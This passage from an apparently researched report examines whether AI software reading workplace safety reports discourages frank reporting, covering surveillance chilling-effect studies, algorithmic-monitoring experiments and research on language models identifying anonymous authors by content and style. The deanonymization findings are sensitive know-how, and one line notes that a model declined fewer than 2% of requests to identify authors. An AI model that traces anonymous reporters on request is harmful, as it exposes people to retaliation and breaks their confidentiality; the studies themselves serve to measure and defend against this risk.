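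In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining users' data from companies including Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had gone on for years without most people knowing, so researchers could look for a change in behaviour when the public found out. A hospital would create a similar situation if it ran software on its incident reports for years before telling its staff.

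In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received 81 million views over the 32-month study. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

Penney then used a statistical model to separate a sudden drop from existing trends. Two wars in Gaza had increased traffic to the article on Hamas, which had more than 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Excluding that article, Penney estimated an immediate drop in views of just under 25%. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then began to fall by about 26,000 a month.

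The main objection to any before-and-after comparison is that something else may have changed at the same time. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% that month, which could account for more than half of the drop. Penney therefore repeated the analysis with the 30 terrorism articles that raters had found most sensitive and compared them with articles on less worrying subjects. One version corrected for the fact that each month's figure tends to resemble the previous month's.

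| Group of articles | Fall in June 2013 | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | 26% | 25% |
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% | 7% |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% | not given |

The domestic security articles are the closest match, but their result is unstable. Penney describes their 19% fall as statistically insignificant, but the paper's appendix gives it a p-value of 0.01, which would normally count as significant. After the correction, it is clearly insignificant. Penney had also removed two articles with unusual peaks, and with those included, the fall was only about 3%. The terrorism articles did worse in every version, by 7 to 23 percentage points.

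News events are another difficulty, as the Hamas article shows. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later fall look steeper. Page views also cannot show whether people stopped reading about a subject or read about it elsewhere.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, in Marthews and Tucker's 2015 version, tracks Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries through 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government, a friend or others. After June, searches for terms with an above-average risk of government trouble fell by roughly 10% compared with the rest. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend also fell outside the United States, but not within it.

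The two researchers repeated the analysis for 2012, when there had been no leak, and found no similar drop, so the season was probably not responsible. The fall in US searches for terms that might get someone in trouble with the government also appeared when they compared only the five weeks on either side of the leak. Switching to a more private search engine could explain little of the fall, because the best known, DuckDuckGo, still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of the year.

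Their data were limited, though, because Google publishes a relative index of search interest, not the number of searches, and doesn't fully explain how it calculates the index. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since Penney quotes a fall of only 5% from the same project. A 2017 version, which Festic and colleagues summarise, extended the work to 41 countries and again found significant reductions.

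Monitoring software would stay in a workplace, so it matters how long such effects last. Wikipedia views were still declining when Penney's data ended in August 2014. But Penney also describes an analysis of Bing searches in which users changed their behaviour immediately and the change faded quickly.

### Studies that found little or nothing

Festic and colleagues summarise three studies from 2024 with contrary findings. Maaß and colleagues examined more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets, before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the first two months, but the study found no sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments.

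The sample is large, and like safety reporters, people who comment on a public page already expect strangers to read what they write. But the law was aimed at hate speech, so most commenters may have thought it did not affect them. Volume and tone are also crude measures because they don't show what people left out.

Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after a national security law took effect. They found no direct effect on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. The equivalent in a hospital might be a nurse who stops using the internal system and reports to an outside body instead, so that the hospital loses the information.

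The third study is the most relevant to how an employer should announce its software. Stubenvoll and Binder taught some of their 500 participants, mostly female Austrian students, either facts about data collection or ways to protect their privacy. Neither kind of lesson significantly changed behaviour, and participants who learned the facts reported less of a chilling effect over time. Both this result and the Swiss experiment's could hold, since people in the Swiss experiment read news stories about monitoring and its possible consequences. A plain account of what a program does with reports may be less alarming than a story about someone who got into trouble because of it. But the students had no job at stake, and a brief lesson may have been too weak to affect them either way.

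Penney mentions an earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert, who found little sign that people changed their behaviour when embarrassing choices might become public online. They warned that participants who chose to accept publicity may already have been the most inclined to conform.

Surveys that ask people whether they hold back give varying results. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* cites a poll in which 28% of responding American writers said they had censored themselves after the Snowden leaks. In a Swiss survey by Latzer and colleagues, cited by Festic and colleagues, between 20% and 45% said they held back, depending on the activity.

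Muslim Americans, who had much more reason to expect attention from the authorities, reported far less change. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey in which 70.7% of them believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet activity, yet 89.1% said they had not changed their own. They may have grown used to scrutiny or felt they had nothing to hide. Some may also have been unwilling to tell a pollster they had changed their behaviour.

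### Applying this to safety reports

None of these studies examined monitoring by an employer. Marthews and Tucker came closest, since their raters also judged, on a five-point scale, how likely a search was to cause trouble at work. For each extra point on that scale, searches fell by a further 1.4 points on an index that averaged about 13. But searches that could anger an employer would often worry a family or a government too, and PRISM passed data to the government. The result is consistent with a fear of employers, but these other fears could also explain it.

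The Swiss experiment gives a sense of how large the effect might be. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 reports a year, 800 of which include the reporter's own part in the event. If an announcement about software reduced the odds of including it by as much as monitoring reduced the odds of personal disclosure in Switzerland, the hospital would still receive 1,000 reports, but about 755 would include the reporter's part, 45 fewer than before.

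This estimate is probably too high. Web users often feel alone with their screens, so a reminder that someone is collecting their data changes how they see what they are doing. Safety reporters have chosen to write to an institution and already expect it to read their reports, so they learn only that software will read the reports too. None of these studies compared software with a human reader.

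People who report incidents also have more to gain by speaking up. Someone who decides not to look up "dirty bomb" misses a few minutes of reading, but a nurse who doesn't report a confusing drug label may leave the next patient at risk. A pilot who doesn't report an incident can also lose the relief from penalties that the US aviation system offers.

Other differences suggest that the estimate is too low. Penney found no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted merely for reading Wikipedia, while a safety report can contain an admission that leads to its writer losing a job or a licence. A search shows only that someone was curious, whereas a report describes what its writer did, often on a known date and in a known place.

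An employer's warning would also be more personal, because it would be about staff members' own reports, whereas the Swiss participants read about other people's data. Penney's 2017 survey asked 1,212 internet users how they would react to several imagined situations. Government surveillance and legal notices addressed to them personally were among the strongest deterrents. Respondents also expected to hold back if someone in their social network received such a notice, so word of one colleague's disciplinary hearing might similarly affect a whole ward. These were predictions, and people may misjudge what they would do.

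Most of the reasons to expect a smaller effect are reasons to file a report, while the reasons to expect a larger one mostly concern admitting a mistake in it. The evidence from the internet is therefore more reason to worry about candour than about the number of reports, although a strong sense of duty could lead some people to admit their mistakes too.

The balance will also differ between schemes. The Swiss figures are probably too high for a pilot who files directly with NASA, and more likely to be too low for a nurse whose own manager handles the reports.

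## Is a machine reader feared more than a human one, and do people write differently for it?

Reporters already expect somebody to read their reports, so the effect of software depends partly on how they regard it compared with a human reader. Experiments by two pairs of researchers reached opposite results on this comparison. Neither pair studied incident reports. Their participants were mostly students and people imagining themselves in office or call-centre jobs, and the observer monitored their behaviour or performance.

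### Experiments in which people preferred the machine

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 people. In the first, they offered 117 undergraduates two versions of an app that would track them during a standardised test and text them feedback. Both versions recorded the same things, such as the time spent on each question and how often the student switched screens, but an algorithm analysed the data in one and a company analyst did in the other. About 79% of the students chose the algorithm. After the test, 17% of those who believed an algorithm had tracked them mentioned concerns about judgement, compared with 36% of those who believed a person had.

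In the second experiment, 215 business students rated two job offers. Both employers made staff wear badges that tracked their social interactions, and the offers differed only in whether an algorithm or a human analysed the data. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the human, a gap of about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. They also expected to worry less about other people's opinions under the algorithm (3.95 against 4.70) and to feel freer. Raveendhran and Fast think the students preferred the algorithm because people don't expect software to form an opinion of them, and so feel less pressure to behave in ways that others approve of.

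People preferred the algorithm to a human monitor, but they still rated both jobs below the middle of the scale. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a third employer that did no monitoring, people liked that one best. In the fifth experiment, 1,003 adults imagined that an airline call centre had offered them a smartwatch to track their behaviour. They expected to feel less judged if an algorithm handled the data, but their average rating for feeling judged was still 5.27 out of 7, compared with 5.81 for a person.

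### Experiments in which people resisted it

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the reverse. They first asked 107 people to recall one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. People remembered feeling less free under AI (2.81 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and more inclined to criticise the monitoring, game it, avoid it or leave for another organisation (3.54 against 2.93). Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation.

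The two occasions could have differed in other ways, so Schlund and Zitek next observed people themselves. They had 157 students meet in groups on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. After three minutes, either a research assistant or an account called "AI Technology Feed" told them they were not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions. Students who thought AI was monitoring them listed 6.07 on average, and those with a human observer listed 8.37. When invited to comment on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those with a human observer.

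This comparison was flawed because the assistant delivered the message aloud and then left, whereas the AI account stayed in the meeting throughout. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, and made both observers accounts without video that stayed for the whole task and sent the same written message. The AI group still came up with fewer ideas (6.18 against 7.74), though the gap was smaller. The AI group also felt less free, by 0.7 points, and 12% of them criticised the monitoring, while nobody in the other group did.

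That sense of lost freedom statistically accounted for the complaints but not for the drop in ideas. Schlund and Zitek had expected people to hold back ideas to regain control, but they accept that participants may have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating. Nobody watches a nurse type a safety report, so if live observation merely distracts people, the drop in ideas has little bearing on reports that software reads the next day. Such software could still provoke complaints and a sense of lost freedom.

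### How far the purpose explains the difference

One possible explanation is that people accept software that helps them and resent software that grades them. Both pairs of researchers tested this. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone. An algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their own development. In Raveendhran and Fast's third experiment, 1,101 employed adults imagined wearing a badge that tracked their interactions. The employer would either base personnel decisions on the data or use it only to give the wearer feedback.

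| Experiment and measure (1 to 7) | Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek: sense of autonomy | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Schlund and Zitek: sense of autonomy | Development | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Raveendhran and Fast: willingness to accept tracking | Personnel decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Raveendhran and Fast: willingness to accept tracking | Feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 |

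In the sales experiment, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person only when the purpose was to evaluate them. When the purpose was development, they felt slightly more autonomy under the algorithm, but that difference could easily be chance. The purpose made more difference than the observer. Switching from evaluation to development raised the sense of autonomy under the algorithm by 0.69 points, nearly twice the gap between the algorithm and the person. Intentions to quit followed the same pattern, though more weakly.

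The badge experiment doesn't fit this explanation. People were more willing to accept the algorithm even when the employer would use the data for personnel decisions, and the size of this preference did not differ significantly between the two purposes. Purpose can therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

The algorithm's task may explain some of the rest. The badge's algorithm analysed data, and the company made the decisions. In the sales experiment, the algorithm's analysis of conversations was itself the evaluation, and much in a conversation depends on circumstances. Schlund and Zitek cite research in which people doubted that algorithms could take context into account. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that employees who accept automated tracking may still object to software making personnel decisions. If this is right, people mind a machine less when it counts things than when it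 has to interpret them. A safety narrative consists mostly of circumstances, so it is more like a sales call than a record of screen switches.

In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) report data collected in three waves from 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, saw less fairness and worried more about privacy. These attitudes were related to whether they intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance. When workers thought the system took their behaviour out of context, the damage to trust and perceived fairness was greater, but the effect on privacy concerns was smaller.

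The researchers measured perceptions and did not assign anyone to a system, so distrustful workers may have noticed more surveillance. Still, the pattern suggests how both sets of experiments could be right. Software that misses the circumstances can, for that reason, seem both unfair and less intrusive. But the evidence on privacy is mixed. *I'll Be Watching You* (Schlund and Zitek, 2021), a conference poster covering four studies, reported that people felt AI monitoring invaded their privacy more than monitoring by human managers did.

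Both pairs of researchers ran their experiments before ChatGPT made language models familiar. A reporter who now believes that software can follow a whole story may worry less about unfair treatment, but may also no longer be reassured by the thought that software can't form an opinion.

### Confiding in a machine

People who file a report choose to tell somebody something, so research on interviews is closer to their situation than research on being watched at work. Raveendhran and Fast summarise three examples. Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that people in a clinical interview were more willing to disclose sensitive information when they believed their virtual interviewer was automated. Pickard and colleagues found in 2016 that people preferred a human interviewer for less sensitive subjects and a virtual one for more sensitive subjects, depending on how capable the interviewer seemed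 of judging them. In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler combined earlier studies and found that people disclosed more about themselves in computer surveys, especially compared with face-to-face interviews and when the questions were sensitive.

This is the best evidence that automation could make reports franker. A ship's officer might find it easier to type "I fell asleep" into a form than to say it to a superintendent. But embarrassment is only one reason for keeping quiet. An admission to an employer's software can also put the speaker's job at risk, which a survey or clinical interview rarely does.

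In *Technology Advancements for Whistleblowing Reporting Platforms*, Gao tested human and virtual agents with employees who had witnessed questionable practices at work and could report them by telephone or online. By telephone, employees were more inclined to report to a live agent because they felt more supported. Online, they were more inclined to report to a virtual agent, which they thought was more efficient and gave them more control. They saw no significant difference in anonymity between telephone and online reporting, although companies often promote online reporting as more anonymous.

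Gao's results suggest that the better recipient depends on the channel. They offer some support both for schemes such as ASRS and CIRAS, whose staff telephone reporters, and for an online form that asks its own follow-up questions. However, Gao measured intentions to blow the whistle, and whistleblowers usually report what someone else did. Someone reporting their own mistake may want support just as much but has more to lose from a lasting written record.

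Anonymity may matter less than a credible promise to keep the reporter's name secret. *Whistleblowing in public accounting* describes a survey of 122 auditors, who were significantly less likely to report wrongdoing internally if the firm would disclose their identity. It made no significant difference whether the report was anonymous or the firm knew the name and protected it. This suggests that a confidential scheme can collect names without discouraging reporting, provided that people believe the names will be kept secret.

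Case IQ, which sells software for handling workplace complaints, found in its own survey that nearly 70% of US employees had no concerns about AI-powered whistleblowing tools. The share was lower in other countries, including France and Canada. The company has an interest in the result, and people's comfort with a tool for reporting misconduct is a poor guide to what they would admit about themselves.

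### Replacing the manager or helping the manager

In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, a device always collected the data, so participants were choosing between software alone and software plus a human analyst. They preferred software alone. A hospital program that sent reports around the unit manager would be closer to that option, and a tool for the manager to search reports would be closer to the other.

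None of these experiments compared an unaided human reader with one who had software, though adding software is probably the most common change in practice. They therefore don't show that a manager with software is worse than a manager without it. Raveendhran and Fast also leave open whether people would resist an algorithm more if they knew its results would eventually reach their supervisor.

Their fourth experiment does show that it matters, at least a little, who the human is. They asked 1,063 adults to imagine a company that tracked its staff with badges. Among those who disliked the monitoring, the average intention to quit was 3.96 out of 7 when an algorithm analysed the data, 4.29 when an outside analyst did and 4.63 when an analyst from the company's own personnel department did. The difference between the algorithm and the in-house analyst was probably not due to chance, though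 the smaller difference between the algorithm and the outside analyst could be. An independent human recipient, such as NASA, may therefore give people much of the comfort they find in a machine.

Answers from aviation staff also suggest that the people behind the software worry them more than the software itself. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey in which 231 aviation professionals gave EASA their views on eight imagined uses of AI. None involved safety reports, but two involved monitoring, and respondents answered separate questions about the system and the data for each.

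| Imagined system | Comfortable with the monitoring | Trusted that the data would stay private |
|---|---|---|
| AI listens to conversations between pilots and controllers for misunderstandings | 62% | 45% |
| AI measures a pilot's heart, brain and eye activity to judge workload | 48% | 37% |

In both cases, more people were comfortable with the monitoring than trusted that the data would stay confidential. One respondent wrote that the second system would be finished as soon as pilots knew "their employer can use all the monitored data against them". Three-quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI systems, so the sample is not typical of flight crews. Crews with less experience of AI might be less comfortable with the monitoring itself.

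### How companies changed their wording for software

Writers who dislike a reader can stay silent or choose their words with that reader in mind. The best evidence that people adjust their wording for machines comes from finance. US-listed companies must file annual and quarterly reports, which many investors read with software. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) examined 359,819 of these filings from 2003 to 2016 to see whether companies had adapted their writing to this software.

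Cao and colleagues first estimated how many machine readers each company could expect, using the log of downloads from the regulator's website. They counted an internet address as a machine if it was a known web crawler or if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day, which a person is unlikely to do.

They needed to separate words that software scores as negative from words that people find negative. For years, researchers and investors had measured the tone of financial documents with a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative words designed for finance, and it became a leading standard for software. If companies were writing for machines, they should have started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, with no similar change for words on the Harvard list.

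Up to 2010, use of negative words from the new list had moved in parallel among the third of companies with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest. Afterwards, the first group cut its use of those words relative both to the other group and to its own use of negative words from the Harvard dictionary. Better news alone should have made both kinds of negative word rarer. These companies also used fewer words that the new lists classed as uncertain or litigious. On conference calls, where investors' software can analyse voices, their managers sounded more positive and excited.

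Loughran and McDonald had predicted this, writing that people who know that readers are using a document to value a firm are likely to "be circumspect and avoid negative language".

Companies have much stronger reasons than safety reporters to tailor their writing to software. They have investors to please and staff to redraft each report, and some reportedly test drafts on algorithms before publishing them. A nurse may write a report at the end of a shift and seldom learns how software coded it. The nurse's motive would be to avoid blame, and it weakens as the threat of blame does, so reporters who trust their protections have little reason to reword anything.

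Reporters may also not know what to avoid. In finance, the turning point was the publication of a list. Safety programmes publish lists too, and a seafarer who looked up the SafeMTS codes would find "Carelessness" and "Complacency/Laziness" among them. An organisation that adopts such labels gives its staff a reason to word their reports to avoid them. It could partly remove that reason by choosing codes that describe conditions instead of character.

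A company can often get past a word list by using a synonym, but that would not be enough to get past a language model. In the watertight-door report, calling the bump an accident did not prevent the "Carelessness" code. The writer would have had to leave out the chair to avoid that code. Better software could therefore lead guarded reporters to withhold facts rather than just change their wording.

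### Guessing what the machine wants

Job applicants present themselves differently when they expect software to assess them, even though they rarely know how it will score them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, compared how people present themselves to AI and human assessors. According to the University of St. Gallen, the research comprised twelve studies with 13,342 participants and included both real job applications and online experiments. People who expected AI to assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) explains that they believed AI gives the most weight to analytical qualities. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* adds that they played down empathy and creativity.

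These applicants were competing for something, and safety reporters usually are not. But the studies show that a belief about the reader can change what people write even if the belief is wrong. A pilot with similar assumptions might submit a list of times, altitudes and procedures. Some of that would help an analyst, but the pilot might leave out a vague sense that the approach was rushed, or the reason a wrong turn had seemed right at the time. Such details often explain an error.

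People may also write differently if they know their reports will train an AI system, a use for which European pilots' organisations want separate consent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies in which people accepted or refused proposed splits of a sum of money. Those who knew their choices would train an AI behaved differently, and the change could become a habit. Similarly, a reporter might describe what the system ought to learn, such as the official procedure, instead of the shortcut the crew took. Nobody appears to have tested this with safety reports.

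### One near miss, written twice

An invented example shows what guarded writing can cost. A nurse on a night shift sets a morphine pump to ten times the right rate and notices in time. The frank report reads:

> At 03:40 I set up a morphine infusion and keyed in 18 ml an hour instead of 1.8. The pump showed a dose warning, and I cleared it without reading it because it comes up on almost every infusion. A second nurse should check the rate, but the only other nurse was with a patient who was getting worse, and at night we often skip the check. About three minutes later I happened to look at the display again and stopped the pump. I told the doctor. The patient was fine.

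A more guarded nurse might write this:

> During the night shift, staff noticed an infusion pump running at the wrong rate. They stopped it within minutes and told the doctor. The patient was not harmed.

The guarded report accurately describes the event, the response and the outcome, and it would pass most checks for completeness. But it leaves out nearly everything the hospital could act on.

| Detail missing from the guarded report | What the hospital could do with it |
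|---|---|
| The nurse typed 18 instead of 1.8 | Set the pumps to block doses ten times too high |
| The dose warning appears on almost every infusion | Change the limits that trigger it |
| Nurses often skip the second check at night | Add staff or design a check that one nurse can do |
| The nurse noticed the error by chance | Recognise that neither safeguard worked |

The short version could also mislead. A person reading it might suspect a faulty pump and send the pump for repair. Software might add a cause that the report didn't give, as the model in the Swiss hospital test sometimes did when a report described no contributing factors. The database would then contain a plausible entry with no sign that anything was missing.

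The nurse would have had reasons to write the guarded version for a human manager too, but making reports searchable adds another. Anyone who searched the reports for skipped checks would find only the frank version.

Both versions count as one medication near miss without harm, so the monthly total is the same. Suppose the hospital receives 20 reports a year about wrong pump rates, and 12 of them mention the constant warnings. If nine of those 12 writers become guarded, the hospital still receives 20 reports, but only three mention the warnings. Software that groups similar reports may then miss the problem, and a manager comparing the two years could conclude that the hospital had largely fixed it.

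## Can software trace a report to the person who wrote it?

A nurse may be more willing to write frankly if nobody can tell who wrote the report, but removing the name doesn't guarantee anonymity. A reader may still identify the writer by matching facts in the narrative with rosters, logs or public records, or by matching the writing with other texts by the same person. Language models have recently become much better at both, although nearly all the evidence comes from online posts, interviews and academic writing.

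### From 3,000 people to one

Suppose a construction company with 3,000 staff receives an unsigned report about a load that swung towards a scaffold. The writer names the harbour project, which employs 40 people, and the night of the incident, when six of them were on shift. The writer also describes losing sight of the signaller from the crane's cab, and only one of the six drives the crane.

A site manager with a roster could work out in minutes who wrote a report, without AI. Software makes it easy to do this for every report in the archive.

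Reporters are better protected when more people could have written the report. If the safety office deletes the driver's role, the number of possible authors should grow from one back to six. But the description of the blocked view from the cab also reveals the driver's role, and the office can't delete it without removing the hazard from the report. Reports are often most useful when only one person could have known what happened, which is also when the reporter is easiest to identify.

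How many people could have written a report depends on what other records the reader has. A stranger searching the de-identified narratives in NASA's *ASRS Database Online* has no crew rosters, but an airline has both the rosters and the flight recordings. In Route Fifty's *NASA applies deep-diving text analytics to airline safety* (2012), NASA researcher Srivastava said he wanted to analyse reports together with flight recorder data, but airlines did not allow anyone to link the two, partly because of privacy. Their refusal protected pilots but also kept analysts from comparing a pilot's account of a rushed approach with the aircraft's actual speed and height.

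### Matching people by the facts they mention

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested matching by content on 987 people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, then had language models look for each person among about 89,000 users. When they limited the system to high-confidence answers, 99% of which were right, it found 45% of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

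A much larger pool of candidates protected people only somewhat better. At a looser setting, where 90% of its answers were right, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The amount people disclosed mattered more. In a separate test on film discussions, the system linked the two sets of posts for 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and for 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

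These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate how well the method would work on people who want to stay anonymous.

Interviews resemble safety reports more closely because each contains one person's account of their work. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI in their jobs, including 125 with scientists. In Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a model with web search tried to identify the 24 scientists who had mentioned a publication, and Li judged that it succeeded with six. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and counted nine correct identifications and two wrong ones. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes a first pass over all 1,250 interviews that produced a high-confidence candidate for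 124 of them, or 9.9%, before anyone had verified the names.

Scientists are unusually easy to identify because their projects end in papers that anyone can find. A nurse's shift is documented in rosters and medication records, which the hospital can search but the public can't.

### Recognising the writer

Some models can now identify an author from a single text, without a list of possible authors or web access. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews written by 3,342 researchers for a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. When the team gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it was right for 76% of a sample of 2,000. The highest possible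 score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

Of the texts in these studies, the reviews are probably the most like safety reports. They are professional judgements, written for a small readership by people who expected to stay anonymous. But the reviewers were researchers who publish, and the model could identify only people whose writing was probably in its training data. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, a discussion site, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by the most active users and 2% of comments by people who had not posted in the same forum during the previous year.

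The model relied on content as well as style. Its explanations mentioned technical reasoning and earlier research more often when it was right, and layout and structure more often when it was wrong. An editor who changed only the wording would therefore leave some clues in place.

An employer would usually be choosing among a few people, which may make the task easier. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites accuracy of about 85% in picking the author of a blog post or film review from ten candidates. Incident reports may be harder to attribute, because nurses on a ward all write about the same pumps and night shifts, whereas bloggers choose their own subjects.

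In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the right author first in 42% of cases. Twenty human researchers did so in 11%, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing, so they are a poor standard of comparison.

The model could also give a shortlist, which included the true author 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. When they worked on very similar topics, this fell to about 51%, even though the lists were longer, averaging 2.78 names. Drawing that many names at random from five would include the author 56% of the time, so these shortlists were no better than chance. The models in this study were much weaker than Fable 5.2, and newer ones may tell close colleagues apart. Still, people do seem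 somewhat harder to identify when the other candidates share their job and vocabulary.

### Short, technical, edited reports

Safety reports are harder to trace to their authors than most of these texts, partly because many are short. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The frank report about the morphine pump is about 90 words long. Reports also use standard terms, and analysts may edit reports or merge several accounts of one event. Most nurses and deckhands have published little under their own names, so a model has not learned how they write.

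Unlike these researchers, an employer knows that the writer is almost certainly on its payroll, and it has emails and earlier signed reports to compare with the unsigned one. No published study appears to have tested how often an employer could identify a safety reporter this way. For most frontline staff, though, the facts in the report are probably a greater risk than the style, because the employer can check them against a roster even if the writer has never published anything.

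The closest study of incident reports measured the risk of identifying patients, not the people who wrote the reports. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) examined Canada's national database of harmful drug reactions. It concluded that re-identification was demonstrably plausible only for patients who had died, and simulated matching those records with obituaries. The study predates language models, but it shows how much the risk depends on whether there is another record to match. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a broader review, concludes that the risk remaining after de-identification is hard to quantify.

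### What the defences cost the analyst

Removing names is the most common defence, but the software that does it can miss many of them. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one trained program found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. An organisation therefore has to test such software on its own reports.

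Software that removes every name from a report still leaves the facts in it. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, ran an existing tracing method on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 that it verifiably traced to one person or a small group. They anonymized these interviews in several ways, then had three models with web search try to identify the speakers again. To measure how much content was lost, they counted the surviving links between facts about the speaker and things the speaker had said.

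| Treatment | Still identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One short instruction to a model to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting by an earlier method | 10–12 | 66% |
| Repeated rewriting by the team's own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Replacing words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The team chose interviews that were already traceable, so typical texts would lose less information. The losses still matter to a safety analyst, because the missing quarter consists of links such as the one between being new to a ship and misreading its alarm panel, which an analyst studying training would need.

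Rewriting can also hide a person's style. Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase a set of private peer reviews. That model and one other could each attribute about 41% of the original reviews to their writers, but only 15% of the paraphrased ones. For research papers, paraphrasing lowered one model's score only from 35% to 31%. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that models keep the core content of texts they rewrite but reduce variation in the complexity of the writing by 21–50%. A muddled account from an exhausted officer might therefore come out as tidy as everyone else's. Keeping the original report would preserve signs like these, but the writer's protection would then depend on who can open it.

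Broader categories can make data less useful, as happened with NASA's survey of airline pilots in the early 2000s. NASA had promised that nobody would be able to trace an answer to a pilot. A freedom of information request and the publicity that followed led it to publish the answers in redacted form. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) reports that researchers could not see seasonal patterns, such as more bird strikes in summer, because NASA gave only the year of each interview. Pilots were recalling events from the previous 30 to 90 days, so with a 60-day period, about a sixth of the events reported in one year's interviews could have happened the year before.

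A second release restored some detail but put each type of event in a separate file, with the pilots in a different random order each time. This prevented anyone from combining a pilot's answers to identify them, since two answers that each fit six people may together fit only one. It also prevented researchers from spotting pilots who had given implausible answers throughout. The Council noted that NASA could have published more totals of flying hours without endangering anyone's confidentiality.

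Once a reporting program deletes the link between a report and its reporter, as NASA does, it can no longer ask that person follow-up questions. Deleting the link also doesn't affect other copies of the report, such as those that airlines keep when they pass reports on to NASA.

A closed environment avoids most of these losses by leaving the text intact and restricting who can read it. Delegates quoted in *Toward the Development of Data Governance Standards for Using Clinical Free-Text Data* wanted trusted access and an audit trail. They also thought organisations should treat extracts of clinical text as potentially identifiable, because there is no agreed standard for when de-identification is good enough. But a closed environment prevents outsiders from examining the reports. If NASA adopted this approach for aviation, it would have to close a database that anyone can now search.

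Closing the system does little to protect a reporter whose own manager has access. Protecting that reporter requires limits on queries, such as refusing to show results for groups of fewer than ten people, perhaps backed by a legal ban on tracing reporters. This limit would have protected the crane driver, but it would also hide a hazard that affects only one six-person crew. An organisation can't rely on the model to refuse identification requests either, since Fable 5.2 declined fewer than 2% of them in Desai and colleagues' tests.

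### When the software names the wrong person

Tracing software can wrongly name someone who never filed a report. Lermen and colleagues show that the share of names that are correct depends heavily on how often the true author is among the candidates. Suppose an airline searches 1,000 de-identified reports from a public database for its own pilots, who wrote 100 of them. The software correctly names the author for 45 of those 100 and gives no name for the other 55. It also wrongly names one of the airline's pilots for 5% of the 900 reports by other airlines' pilots, or 45 reports. Half of the 90 names are therefore wrong.

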